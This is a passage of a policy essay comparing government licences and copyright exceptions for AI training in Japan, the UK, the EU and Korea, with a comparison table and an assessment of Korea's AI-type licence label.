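Japan's Public Data License allows anyone to copy, translate and adapt government web content, including for profit, if they cite the source. Its terms exclude figures, simple tables and graphs because copyright doesn't protect them (デジタル庁, *公共データ利用規約 第1.0版 (PDL 1.0)*, 2025). A site can also set separate rules for particular content.

When officials drew up the predecessor to Japan's public data licence, ministries objected that their web content was too varied for a single Creative Commons attribution licence, according to デジタル庁's *「公共データ利用規約（第 1.0版）」の解説* (2024), a commentary by Japan's Digital Agency. The agency argues that applying the same terms to all works makes them easier to combine.

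Developers often won't need the licence for training, though. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act allows uses that are not meant to let anyone "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work, as long as they do not unreasonably harm the owner. Training on a housing report to learn how officials write fits that description, and so does training on many privately owned works. Under official guidance summarised in the UK government's report, the exception doesn't cover output similar to a protected work, data sets sold specifically for analysis, material behind technical restrictions, or chatbots that retrieve a work and repeat its text.

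For a government report, the licence fills the last of these gaps by letting a Japanese chatbot quote the report as long as it cites the source. Requiring credit for quotation but not for training is roughly the right rule.

### The rules side by side

The table assumes that the government body owns all the rights in its work and that the document raises no privacy problem.

| Rule | Is permission needed? | Must the user name the source? | Commercial training | Works beyond the government's own |
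| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal works | No, within the United States | No | Allowed | No; developers argue fair use for other works |
| UK Open Government Licence | Yes, and the licence grants it to everyone | Yes, but unclear for training | Allowed | No |
| UK Open Justice Licence | Yes, by separate application | Depends on the separate licence | Only with that licence | No |
| EU public-sector licences | Yes, on terms that vary | Often | Depends on the licence | No |
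| EU general mining exception | No, unless the owner has opted out | No | Allowed | Yes |
| Japan's Public Data License | Yes, and the licence grants it to everyone | Yes | Allowed | No |
| Japan's copyright exception | No, within its limits | No | Allowed | Yes |
| Korea, Type 0 | Yes, and the label grants it to everyone | No | Allowed | No |
| Korea, AI type | Yes, and the label grants it for training | No, on the likely reading | Allowed | No |

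Korea's labels have favorable terms on credit and commercial use, but they cover only the works that carry them. A Japanese or European developer can apply the same copyright exception to a ministry's report and a private individual's blog, while a Korean developer has to check whether the report has a label and make a fair use argument for the blog.

### A permission for one purpose

Permissions limited to machine analysis are common. Japan, the EU and Singapore grant them through statutory exceptions that cover everybody's works. India has proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, with payments to copyright owners. Korea is unusual in putting this limit in a voluntary licence, which each institution can choose to attach to its own works.

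A Type 1 report with the AI type added best shows the merit of this design. Anyone who reprints the report must still credit the source, so readers can check the figures, but developers can train on it without a credit because a private training copy has no readers. The combination also gives Korean government works roughly the same treatment as Japanese works get from the exception and the licence together. Britain could clear up the doubt about the OGL with a one-sentence waiver of the credit for training.

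For Types 2 to 4, the argument depends on what institutions would do if Type 0 were the only alternative. Suppose an agency has 100 photographs under Type 4. If offered only Type 0, it might release 20 of them. If offered both labels, it might put 10 under Type 0 and add the AI type to 60. Developers could then train on 70 photographs instead of 20, but a guidebook publisher could print only 10 instead of 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The Japanese ministries' resistance to a single open licence suggests that this kind of caution is realistic. But an easy middle option can also attract officials who would otherwise have opened a work fully, leaving everyone who doesn't train models with fewer rights to use it.

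The narrower permission may also be cheaper to obtain from outside copyright holders. A freelance photographer who sells prints of a palace has good reason to refuse Type 0, which would let anyone else sell them, but she might allow AI training on her photographs for a modest fee.

A licence for one purpose has to define that purpose, and AI products often go beyond it. Korea's AI type probably doesn't cover a chatbot that looks up documents, and a similar British service that indexes judgments in bulk would probably need the separate licence for computational analysis. Although the two governments took opposite approaches, a company building a legal assistant may have to ask permission in both countries. Type 0 avoids this problem. If Korea keeps the AI type, it should at least state whether the label covers fine-tuning, evaluation and retrieval, three of the uses that the British guidelines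 more or less tell departments to consider.

More licences also mean more confusion, which is why the National Archives wants to keep the number of British licences down, according to Day in *Help us improve Government Licensing guidance*. The design company IF studied the British system for the Archives and reports in *Unlocking the value of public sector information* that people feared making mistakes and did not always trust the licence to protect them. They had these problems with a licence intended to be simple, and Korea now has nine possible labels.

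COMMUNIA's *Open letter* (2026) also objects on fairness grounds to licence conditions that depend on who the user is. The AI type is open to everyone, but it most helps companies with a lot of computing power. The EU proposal, by contrast, would let public bodies treat very large companies more strictly.

Neither Korean label requires AI companies to give anything in return for using the works. Day points out that private owners can take their material offline if they dislike how AI companies use it, but public bodies have to keep publishing much of theirs. COMMUNIA (2026) suggests charging for services such as bulk downloads while leaving the licence open. This would suit Korea better than adding conditions to the labels. An agency could charge a company what it costs to supply a million cleaned files, while still letting a student download one report for free.

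On balance, Type 0 is the better label for text that an institution wholly owns and has no reason to control, such as most press releases. The AI type is worth its extra complexity when credit still helps readers, or when an outside owner or a cautious institution would otherwise refuse permission. It is a poor substitute when the only obstacle to using Type 0 is an official's habit of choosing the stricter label.
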